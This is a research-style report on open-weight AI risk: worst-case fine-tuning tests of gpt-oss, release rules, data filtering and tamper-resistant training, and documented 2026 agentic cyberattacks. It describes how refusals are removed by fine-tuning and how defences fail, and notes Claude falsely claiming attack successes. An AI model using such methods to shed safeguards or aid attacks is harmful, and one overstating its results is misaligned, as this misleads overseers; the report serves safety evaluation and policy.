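A worst-case test needs a limit on the adversary, because someone with unlimited resources could train a new model and would have no use for gpt-oss. OpenAI assumed a skilled team with good training software, access to specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Its researchers then took the role of that team, using the company's own system for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it practise tasks and rewarding good answers.

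In one arm of the study, OpenAI only removed the model's refusals. The altered model refused almost nothing, and its scores on general benchmarks did not drop much. In the other arm, OpenAI also tried to increase the model's abilities, and produced one version for biology and one for cyberattack. It trained the biology version on specialist material and had it practise with a web browser. The cyber version practised on 264 hacking challenges with a terminal and a browser. OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions and saw no cheating.

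Comparing the two arms helped the researchers see where the gains came from. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from the browser. Neither made much difference on the cyberattack tasks. The original model never refused them, and in 74% of cases the retrained one didn't try to browse.

### The biology results

OpenAI compared the biology version with its closed model o3 and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what someone could get out of o3 with jailbreaks.

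| Test | Human experts | Retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts; about level with the three open-weight models |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (consensus answer) | Between the two expert scores; one point above o3; about level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% (median); 54% (consensus) | Below both expert scores; slightly above R1-0528 |
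| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below the experts; clearly above the three open-weight models |

o3 did better than the retrained model on three of the four tests. Most of the expert scores come from OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, which puts o3 first on practical knowledge too. The two documents used slightly different versions of gpt-oss, so their numbers don't match exactly.

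The retrained model was good at written questions but poor at working out why an experiment had failed. This weakness strongly influenced the decision. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the study's methods, points out that o3 had already passed expert level on all of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests except the one on published protocols. An outside reviewer recommended dropping that test from the criteria because it is an imperfect measure of real troubleshooting. OpenAI kept it, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap, and added the test on unpublished protocols.

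SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, also tested the model. On its four automated tests, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than R1-0528 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include them.

### The cyber results

Retraining had little effect on the model's cyberattack ability. On professional-level hacking challenges, the cyber version scored slightly higher than the original, a difference within the margin of error, and three points lower than o3. OpenAI also tried other training methods and had the model choose the best of several possible next steps, but none of this added more than four points.

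Every model scored zero on five simulated networks when given no hints. Wallace and colleagues indicate some success with hints, but the model card reports none. This is good evidence that the models of 2025 could not run such attacks alone. But because every model failed, the test gives little indication of how close the next one is to succeeding.

Wallace and colleagues also estimated how far repeated attempts could take an attacker. Their formula allows for attempts that resemble one another:

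share of challenges solved in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the success rate of a single attempt, and α describes how much each new attempt adds. Attempts are independent when α is 1, but when α is 0.5, 100 attempts are only as likely to succeed as 10 independent ones. Based on a fit to the results, solving 75% of the professional challenges would take an estimated 367 attempts. Making that many attempts is probably realistic only for a well-funded attacker working on a private copy of a program.

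### Absolute and marginal rules

A developer can judge the worst-case version of a model by two rules, and OpenAI applied both. The absolute rule is based on whether that version crosses a danger threshold, and the marginal rule on whether it is more dangerous than what people can already download.

OpenAI's absolute threshold was the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained versions did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cyberattack. On marginal risk, OpenAI found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. These findings contributed to its decision to release the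 weights.

The comparison with other open-weight models covered only biology. OpenAI compared the cyber version only with o3, so for cyber risk, the case for release depended on the absolute rule.

In biology, OpenAI retrained its own model, gpt-oss, but not its competitors' models. This uneven comparison makes the conclusion safer, because if retraining would also have improved the other models, gpt-oss added even less to what was available than the scores suggest.

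A model's marginal result can also change when other developers release new models. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the work, and their biology scores were close enough to those of gpt-oss that releasing it no longer looked like a significant advance.

### How small steps add up

Suppose the danger threshold on some test is 50% and the best downloadable model scores 30%. Several developers then release models in turn, each applying a marginal rule that allows a gain of up to three percentage points over the best model already available.

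| Release | Best model before | New model | Marginal rule (at most 3 points higher) | Absolute rule (below 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 33% | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | 33% | 36% | Pass | Pass |
| 3 | 36% | 39% | Pass | Pass |
| 4 | 39% | 42% | Pass | Pass |
| 5 | 42% | 45% | Pass | Pass |
| 6 | 45% | 48% | Pass | Pass |
| 7 | 48% | 51% | Pass | Fail |

If a developer releases a model every two months, and each scores three points higher than the best model already available to download, the best score rises from 30% to 51% in 14 months. Each increase might go unnoticed, since some of OpenAI's tests had margins of error several points wide.

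A developer can also measure the gain since a fixed date. If the limit were 10 points above the original 30%, the fourth release would fail, well before the danger threshold. But this only works if all developers use the same starting point. Wallace and colleagues warn about this gradual rise and say developers need to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

The two rules conflict when a model is above the danger threshold but equally dangerous models are already available. A developer can argue that withholding the model would achieve little. The counterargument is that another release still makes such models cheaper or easier to get, and that a threshold loses its purpose if all developers may ignore it once one has crossed it.

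Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) support the absolute rule in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI. They call for suspending the release of any model that crosses a "red line", meaning an outcome the developer treats as unacceptable. They also argue for stricter thresholds for open weights than for closed models, because a closed model's host can still limit misuse after release.

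DeepSeek combines the rules. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes the policy it published on 3 December 2026, which sorts each new model into one of three tiers:

| Tier | Capability in a given risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the frontier of closed models | Red-line analysis, safeguards and approval by an internal committee |
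| L3 | At least equal to the frontier | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red line, also with committee approval |

In the example above, all seven releases would have counted as L2 or higher, so each would have faced a red-line analysis. This is an improvement on a purely marginal rule, but it depends on where the red lines are. According to the Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, DeepSeek says it bases the red lines mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. The company's own committee applies them, although it can invite outside experts.

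### What malicious fine-tuning can miss

Simulated tampering gives a lower bound on what an adversary could extract from a model, though a higher one than an ordinary test gives. Tse and colleagues describe it as a way to get tighter upper bounds, but it shows only how dangerous the testers could make the model, and a more skilled team might make it more dangerous.

The result therefore depends on the developer's skill and computing power. OpenAI is among the best at this kind of training, so few adversaries in 2025 could have done much better with the same budget. A small developer with a weaker training system would get lower scores from the same weights, making its model look safer than it is. Outside specialists could do the retraining instead, but the developer would have to trust them with an unreleased model.

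Even OpenAI's attempt had gaps. Wallace and colleagues list relatively small training sets, simple scaffolds and a lack of practice on previously unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biological material out of the model's original training data but did not test what would happen if an adversary put it back.

Better scaffolds can improve a model's best performance after release, as Tencent's did for GLM-5.1. An outside reviewer recommended that OpenAI apply one scaffolding method, choosing the best of several attempts, to all its tests. OpenAI tried a version of it on the cyber tests but declined to rerun all the tests because it expected little further gain.

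Narrow training can also miss the effects of broader improvements. The cyber version of gpt-oss often failed for reasons that had little to do with hacking, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools or abandoning promising approaches too soon. Training on hacking puzzles did little to fix these faults. A company that retrained gpt-oss as a better office assistant might fix them without thinking about cyberattacks, and then publish the result. METR gives a similar example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then releases the new weights. OpenAI's threat model assumed a certain level of resources and excluded actors who had more.

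GLM-5.3's results suggest that this gap can be large. Z.ai trained the same base model further, and GLM-5.3 took full control of some programs in an Anthropic test where GLM-5.2 had never succeeded. Ideally, a worst-case test of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 would have predicted what Z.ai achieved two months later. Z.ai may have spent far more than the adversary OpenAI imagined, so this example doesn't show that a criminal group could have done the same. A state agency might have been able to.

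### What outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers received an early draft of the study, details of the training data and a one-hour question session. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent. OpenAI says it acted on nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to eight. Some changes improved the measurements. For example, OpenAI corrected a version of the published-protocols test that had overestimated performance, trained the model on more protocol errors and reported refusals separately from real failures.

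In its deliberately narrow review, METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its statement. METR says this did not change its conclusions, though OpenAI had it remove a reference to an earlier draft.

METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI didn't share its biology thresholds or the reasoning behind them, though it told METR that it had set them internally in advance. OpenAI also describes its decision as a holistic judgement that considers threat models and safeguards as well as scores. Outsiders can therefore assess how hard OpenAI tried to make the model dangerous, but they can't check whether the result was below the thresholds. Publishing the thresholds before the test would let outsiders check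 this and make it harder for a developer to change them after seeing the scores.

### Which developers have published such tests?

The closest published parallel to OpenAI's study comes from the American company Thinking Machines, which released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the company retrained both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The retrained models gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

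Thinking Machines' test corresponds to the refusal-removal arm of OpenAI's study. The company does not report training the models to be better at biology or hacking, and it gives no scores, so readers can't see how close the comparison was. It gave early access to four outside organisations, and one of them, FAR.AI, tested for dangerous capabilities in the same fields.

Thinking Machines based its decision mainly on marginal risk. In assessing that risk, it compared test scores and also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make existing dangerous capabilities easier to use. OpenAI had acknowledged that such factors might matter but had used test scores as its only measure.

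Other developers have tested models before release without publishing a comparable study, as Meta did with Code World Model. DeepSeek's new policy requires tests without the filters that run on its servers, which is closer to the conditions of self-hosting. But Liu does not mention a requirement to retrain the model, and a model can still refuse harmful requests without those filters.

Tse and colleagues say that developers should treat worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before releasing weights. Z.ai endorsed that position in November 2026, three months after announcing GLM-5.3. The framework's account of that release does not mention harmful retraining.

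Many developers publish no safety results. The Bulgarian report cites an October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies. Only about 31 of the models (3.6%) had published safety test results. The total covers several years and probably includes many small models that wouldn't need a worst-case test, so it doesn't show how many dangerous models went untested. Some companies may also have run tests without publishing the results. CTC Sentinel (2026) notes that developers measure safety against their own standards and have no obligation to publish what they find.

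Cost explains only part of this. Anthropic reportedly removed GLM-5.3's refusals for a few thousand dollars at most, which any company able to train such a model can afford. Trying to maximise dangerous abilities costs much more and requires specialist data and expert staff.

No published malicious fine-tuning result appears to have stopped a release. OpenAI and Thinking Machines went ahead with theirs, and Z.ai only delayed the GLM-5.3 weights by two weeks. This record is hard to interpret because a developer whose model failed could keep it closed and say nothing. Safety concerns can also change a model without stopping its release. According to the Bulgarian report, Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber capabilities. Someone would have to retrain these models and test them again to find out whether the reductions would hinder a determined attacker.

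## Can safeguards be built into weights so that they survive modification?

Developers have tried two ways to make safeguards last after release. They can filter hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, or they can train the model so that later tampering either fails or damages the model. Filtering has done much better in tests so far, but mostly on specialised knowledge in biology and medicine, and a user can supply the missing knowledge in a prompt. Neither approach yet offers much protection against the use of models for cyberattacks.

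### Why refusals come off so easily

A model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Refusal training comes later and changes when the model uses that knowledge, but doesn't remove it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes such late changes as a thin "wrapper" around intact abilities. An attacker only has to remove the wrapper, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3.

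"Unlearning" methods go further and try to remove a finished model's knowledge of a subject, but they have mostly failed too. Casper and colleagues report that an attacker can consistently undo the best of them within dozens of steps of further training, where each step updates the weights once using a small batch of examples. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, explain that models aren't organised in a way that lets anyone remove a single capability without affecting others.

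If filtering the training data keeps a model from learning a subject, an attacker has to teach it that subject, which takes more data and computing than recovering knowledge the model already has. Tamper-resistant training leaves the knowledge in the model and is meant to stop attackers from recovering it.

### What Deep Ignorance filtered, and what the models withstood

O'Brien's team, mainly from AISI and the research group EleutherAI, wanted models that knew little about biological threats but were otherwise normal. As a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they used the subjects covered by WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology and the genetic modification of viruses. The answers to these questions are fairly harmless in themselves.

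The filter had two stages. A language model first drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects, and a simple search flagged any training document containing at least two of them. A small classifier then selected which flagged documents to remove. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8–9% of the total. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

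The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the target subjects, but about as well on general knowledge and common sense. The researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them further on the kind of text the filter had removed. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best earlier defences withstood.

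Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore any of the models' missing knowledge, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a defence applied after pretraining that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material. Companies often retrain open-weight models for their own purposes, so a safeguard that fails under harmless training won't last long.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not much. Their attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which would cost around $130 at the rental price Tom's Hardware used in its estimate for GLM-5.3. A larger model would cost more, but someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands. Good training material may be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and the researchers suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands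 of dollars and considerable expert help. That is a serious obstacle for an individual but not for a state agency.

The models were also small and deliberately undertrained, and the tests measured factual knowledge, not laboratory work. Multiple-choice scores can mislead because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on the original WMDP-Bio questions. The team therefore removed the questions that models could guess and added a version that didn't show the answer options.

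### Filtering more finely

A filter that classifies whole documents misses short passages of unwanted text. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned some basic French from occasional phrases in English documents. Removing every such document would discard a lot of good text, so Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject.

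The largest model tested had 1.8 billion parameters. With token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering whole documents was less effective, matching an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging, but even the largest was far smaller than GLM-5.3, which has 700 billion parameters.

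Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to document filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical research text an attacker needed to make the model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At about one billion parameters, the attacker needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after filtering with suppression, about 20 times as many.

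The 2.09 million tokens are only about 0.01% of the text used to train the model originally. They are also far fewer than the 300 million tokens that the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood, but the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, probably long before it learns the specific facts that O'Brien's questions tested. The 20-fold improvement is good evidence that suppression adds something to filtering, but the token count is weak evidence of how much training it would take to restore a dangerous skill.

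Filtering can also fail. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's filter for gpt-oss as an ineffective one, and note that developers rarely publish how much data they remove or how they remove it. In addition to filtering, O'Brien's team taught its models false information about biological threats, but this brought no clear benefit and often increased the models' scores on tests of real knowledge about those threats.

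### What happens when the prompt supplies the knowledge?

A model can use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien's team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. Circuit breaking made models much worse at using the supplied text, so the researchers combined it with filtering. But no combination withstood an attack that first retrained the model and then gave it the abstract.

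A scaffold widens this gap because it can supply the missing information automatically. A chat user has to know which paper to paste in, whereas an agent with a search tool can look up an unfamiliar term, read the result, search again for whatever the first document left out and keep notes. A self-hosting user can also store a collection of papers on the same machine, so that no search company sees the queries. In OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, web browsing was one of the two main sources of improvement in biology.

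O'Brien and colleagues reply that if dangerous information is easy to find, a person could search for it directly, so the model adds little. That argument is fair for a single fact but less convincing for an agent that can read several hundred papers overnight and combine their contents, which many people couldn't or wouldn't do themselves.

However, the test was easy for the models, because the researchers wrote the questions so that a non-expert with the abstract could readily answer them. Finding the right abstract, noticing that a source is wrong and filling in steps that experts leave out are harder. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own fields better than outsiders do, and the same may be true of models. If so, filtering would still slow down an agent with web access. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

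### Training that resists tampering

In tamper-resistant training, the developer usually simulates harmful fine-tuning while the model is still being trained and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack is less effective. TAR is one well-known method.

A more drastic version is meant to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) describes "gradient traps", which are designed so that the many small weight changes that remove the model's refusals also make it less capable. The attacker would be left with a model that no longer refuses but is of little use. The idea goes back to a 2023 paper by Henderson and colleagues, who wanted models that would remain easy to adapt to harmless tasks.

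Relying on self-destruction alone has a weakness, because an attacker who ruins one copy still has the original file and can try again with different settings. The defence therefore has to work against every method the attacker might try, including those that involve no harmful training.

Developers often report that these defences withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best withstand only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them.

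In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test. They attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, trying up to 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. Answers to harmful requests were scored from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly the model complied. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74.

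TAR did best among the five defended versions, but it only reduced the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. It also made the model much less capable. Before any attack, the model with TAR scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Few people would choose to use such a model, and a developer would have little reason to release it.

The researchers also rebuilt seven defences and applied them to three models. One defence, SDD, is designed to make a model's answers worse under harmful training. On the two models that already had safety or instruction training, SDD left the average harmfulness score after attack within 0.04 of the undefended model's. Two other defences badly damaged the Llama models' general abilities and still left them easy to misuse. The study did not test the gradient traps.

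Some defences helped against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples. After careful tuning, one of them cut a model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. This could help a company whose retraining data accidentally includes a little harmful material. Against the full-strength version of the same attack, neither of the two defences the researchers tuned brought the score below 0.82 at any setting.

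Hossain and colleagues tested refusal-based defences but not filtering, so the strong results for filtering still depend on attacks chosen by the people who built the filtered models. Earlier defences looked much weaker once outsiders attacked them, and filtering might too, though there is better reason to expect it to last. EleutherAI has published its filtered models, so anyone can attack them.

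### Why filtering suits cyber poorly

Filtering training data works best on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the data. A model trained without most papers on dangerous viruses can still write good code, summarise contracts and explain photosynthesis. Attacking software, however, mostly requires the same skills as writing it: reading code, working out how a program behaves with unexpected input, and testing one idea after another. Those skills come from a large part of the data and are among the main reasons people use these models.

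Security work overlaps with attack even more closely. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) gives the example of automated penetration testing, which reveals the same weak points to defenders and attackers. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) marks hazardous passages in the training text instead of deleting them. General text was enough to preserve the model's ordinary abilities for biology, but for cyber the researchers had to add 4,173 documents from the field itself. Harmless security knowledge is so close to hazardous material that the model would otherwise be prone to refusing harmless requests.

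Even filtering aimed at medical knowledge makes a model somewhat worse at biology. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, it raised the error measure by 1.27 on medical questions and by 0.44 on biology questions. Developers would find it hard to accept a similar loss of programming ability from filtering aimed at hacking.

Agents also learn skills through practice, and filtering the training text has no effect on skills learned that way. Z.ai, for example, had GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities. A developer could leave out hacking practice but would be unlikely to leave out practice at fixing bugs, and an attacker could add the hacking practice later. General faults, such as mishandling tools, held back OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss, and removing hacking manuals from the training data would not stop a later model from overcoming them.

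Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering training data can limit abilities as intertwined as offensive hacking and defensive security. Developers could still remove narrower material, such as working exploits for particular products, but an agent with web access could often look it up.

SaferAI recorded no refusals from GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told TechCrunch, as The Next Web reports, that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", meaning that safeguards matter as much as the model's abilities. This favours filtering for open-weight models, because it is one of the few safeguards that stay with a downloaded copy. But SaferAI was concerned about both cyber and biology, and filtering is currently a plausible safeguard only for biology.

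Fraud probably resembles cyber in this respect. Writing a persuasive message is an ordinary skill, and O'Brien's team found that filtering doesn't reliably prevent general tendencies such as complying with harmful requests.

### How to measure resistance

A claim that a model "resists tampering" means little without the attacker's budget. Casper and colleagues note that researchers measure this budget in tokens, steps, computing or effort, which makes results hard to compare. For example, a thousand training steps cover about 33 million tokens if each step uses 16 passages of 2,048 tokens, but only about 2 million if each step uses one. A useful report would give the number of steps and tokens, along with the cost of the computing and training material. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack of several thousand steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

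The second requirement is testing against a wide range of attacks, because a defence that stops one often fails against another. Most research has looked at fine-tuning. Pruning a model, merging it with another or compressing it can also weaken safeguards, and many self-hosting users compress their models anyway.

Evaluators also need to measure the model's general capabilities before and after the attack. Measuring before the attack exposes defences like TAR, which make a model safer partly by making it less capable overall. Measuring afterwards shows whether the attacker has gained anything useful. When Hossain and colleagues removed their limit on how much capability the model could lose, one attack on Qwen3-8B produced a very compliant model whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%. Such a model probably can't help much with a difficult task.

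| | O'Brien and colleagues | Hossain and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | Filtering, with and without circuit breaking | Refusal, with and without added defences | Filtering plus suppression |
| Attacker's budget | Up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens | Up to 40 settings per attack in the main test | However many tokens it takes to match an unfiltered model |
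| Range of attacks | Prompts, changes to internal signals, fine-tuning, supplied documents | Nine forms of tampering | Fine-tuning on medical papers |
| Ordinary ability | No observed loss outside biology | Attack may cost at most 10% of the MMLU-Pro score | Small loss on general text |

All three studies tested single answers or text predictions, and none gave the model tools. To measure how filtering affects a self-hosted agent, an evaluator could take a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one, retrain both with the same budget, and run both in the same scaffold with a search tool. The evaluator could then compare how many long tasks each one finishes.

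## Is such misuse happening, and who would notice?

Attackers used open-weight models as agents against real organisations in 2026, and some of those attacks did harm. But no one has confirmed that the model ran on hardware the attacker controlled in any of the main harmful cases. Local hosting may be rare in such attacks or just hard to detect. We can't tell which from the public record, because most of it comes from companies that could read their customers' requests or from attackers who left a server open by mistake.

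### Why most known cases involve closed models

In September 2026, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, published *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*. The commentary judges that most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed-weight models. It gives no count, and its main examples come from reports by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which all sell closed models.

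Those companies are in a good position to find misuse. The developer of a closed model "can see who is using it for what" (Hadley, 2026, *Guardrails Under Test*). In September 2025, for example, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code. It investigated for about ten days and concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had directed Claude at roughly 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the victims and published its findings that November. It estimated from the logs that Claude had done 80–90% of the work, and found that Claude had sometimes claimed successes it hadn't achieved.

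Palo Alto Networks (2025), apparently describing the same campaign, said the attack was "only observable in aggregate". Anthropic could see activity across all the accounts involved, while each victim saw only what happened on its own network. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own server, some victims might still have noticed an intrusion, but no company would have had a record of the whole campaign.

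This difference distorts the public record in a predictable way:

closed-to-private ratio in the record = true ratio × (detection rate for closed models ÷ detection rate for private ones)

As a hypothetical example, suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with closed models and 100 with self-hosted ones, and investigators detect 30 of the first group and 2 of the second. Closed models would then account for 94% of detected attacks but only half of all attacks.

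RUSI is probably right about the documented cases, but they are weak evidence of how often people misuse self-hosted models, because nobody knows what share of private misuse is detected. They are equally weak evidence of a large hidden problem, since the list of known cases would also be short if such misuse were rare.

### The known cases with open-weight models

Accounts of open-weight misuse often cite two cases from 2025, but neither is a confirmed case of harm by a self-hosted model. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had discovered PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment). PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models, through Ollama. Researchers at New York University then recognised PromptLock as their own prototype, which they had uploaded to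 a malware-scanning site while testing it.

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported a real attack in which someone emailed malware called LameHug to Ukrainian officials. The team linked the malware with moderate confidence to a Russian state hacking group. LameHug got its commands from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the model that Wei and colleagues used in their tests, but it used a copy on Hugging Face's servers, so Hugging Face could have seen and blocked the requests.

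The table grades these cases and four later ones as prototype, attempted or harmful. A prototype never reached a real target. An attempted attack had a real target, but there is no confirmed harm from the AI's part in it. A harmful attack led to unauthorised access or theft.

| Case | Model and where it ran | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptLock (August 2025) | gpt-oss-20b, on local hardware | University experiment | Prototype |
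| LameHug (July 2025) | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on Hugging Face's servers | Sent to Ukrainian officials; losses unknown | Attempted |
| DeepSeek agent with Telegram commands (May 2026) | DeepSeek, through its developer's API | All the agent's own attacks failed | Attempted |
| Taiwan's government (July 2026) | Unknown | At least 85 accounts compromised and 2,500 personnel records stolen | Harmful |
| Espionage with Cairn (August–September 2026) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4; host unknown | 10 of at least 19 organisations breached | Harmful |
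| Online shops (from September 2026) | Apparently DeepSeek and Claude Code | Websites of more than 100 companies breached | Harmful |

The grade for the Telegram case depends on separating the agent's work from the hacker's. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, recovered a session in which a Chinese-speaking hacker gave the agent one task. The agent looked for targets, gave up on one product and picked another, but its attacks didn't work on the systems it found because of how they were configured. The same hacker also worked by hand and stole data from three organisations. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hacker Commands DeepSeek via Telegram to Launch Autonomous Attacks* (2026) points out that Unit 42 reports control of 11 other systems but elsewhere confirms only three successful attacks. All of these came from the manual work, so the agent had no successful attacks by either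 count.

The espionage case is the best evidence so far that open-weight agents do harm. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) describes 25 operations that Unit 42 attributes to one person or a small team, probably collecting intelligence for China. The attackers used Cairn, an open-source scaffold, with GLM-5.2 in 13 operations and two versions of DeepSeek V4 in the other 12. They often typed little more than a web domain and a one-line goal. None of the models refused, which matches what CAISI and SaferAI found when they gave GLM-5.2 offensive tasks with no stated criminal purpose.

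At an American teachers' union, the scaffold logged access to more than a million member records. Such logs need checking against the victim's own systems, since agents can overstate their success, as Claude did in 2025. The attackers also did some of the work themselves, and in one operation they gave the agent passwords that someone had already collected. Ten breaches among 19 targets is a much higher success rate than Kimi K3's one complete run in ten on AISI's simulated network. But the attackers could choose their targets and try again with a stronger model, and they counted any way in as a success.

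In the campaign against online shops, one hacker's agents tried more than 1,200 sites and broke into about one in 12, according to The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge, who found the campaign, estimated that it used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or $50 per successful attack. The harm varied, and Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took overall. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said its affected site held only product support information.

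For the attack on Taiwan, even the type of model is unknown. The Israeli security company Dream had 1,395 of the attackers' files but couldn't identify the model behind the agents, according to Tom's Hardware. The scaffolds, Hermes and OpenClaw, were open source, but most scaffolds can send requests to either open-weight or closed models, so their use isn't evidence of an open-weight model. For the same reason, the model type can't be inferred from the scaffolds used in a theft of more than 600,000 card records from online retailers, which the company Gambit Security traced to a user of Cairn and two other open-source scaffolds.

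### How much do these cases change?

In July 2026 Sysdig described an operation it named JADEPUFFER as the first documented case of ransomware run from start to finish by a language model, though companies that sell security products benefit from announcing a "first". Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) replied that a person still directed the model. The attacker also kept no decryption keys and gave no payment address, so the extortion could hardly have worked.

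RUSI's *Beyond the Hype* argued in August that AI was not yet fundamentally changing cybercrime. The espionage case partly supports that view. Unit 42 found that the agents mostly used familiar weaknesses, and concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks but not their complexity. But one person or a few people attacked 19 organisations within two weeks, which would normally take a larger team.

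A later case suggests that agents can do more than repeat old attacks. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) reports that agents attacking East Asian universities found a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging program and used it to get in. Amazon, which investigated, was the fourth security team in about two months to document attacks with Cairn. The four teams may have seen some of the same attackers, so adding up the victims they reported could count some twice.

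### Found by accident

Nearly all the harmful 2026 cases were discovered because the attackers were careless. Fagerland scanned the web for Cairn control panels that anyone could open, found about two dozen in malicious use, and watched some of the attacks as they happened. Amazon found its case through another unprotected Cairn server, and Dream found an archive online. In the Telegram case, the agent started a file server in the wrong folder and exposed the hacker's whole workspace.

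The record therefore overrepresents attackers who don't protect their servers, because an attacker who did the same things behind a password would be missing from it. It probably also overrepresents Cairn, because researchers know how to search for its panels.

Cost is a better indication of whether attackers run their own models. RUSI estimates that a server able to run Kimi K3 costs £31,000–34,000 a month to rent, or at least £220,000 to buy. Fagerland's hacker spent about $5,000 in roughly three weeks. Smaller models run on much cheaper hardware. But as long as some host will serve a strong model without blocking attacks, an attacker who self-hosts one mainly gains privacy, at a high price. Most misuse of the largest open-weight models therefore probably still passes through a company that could record it.

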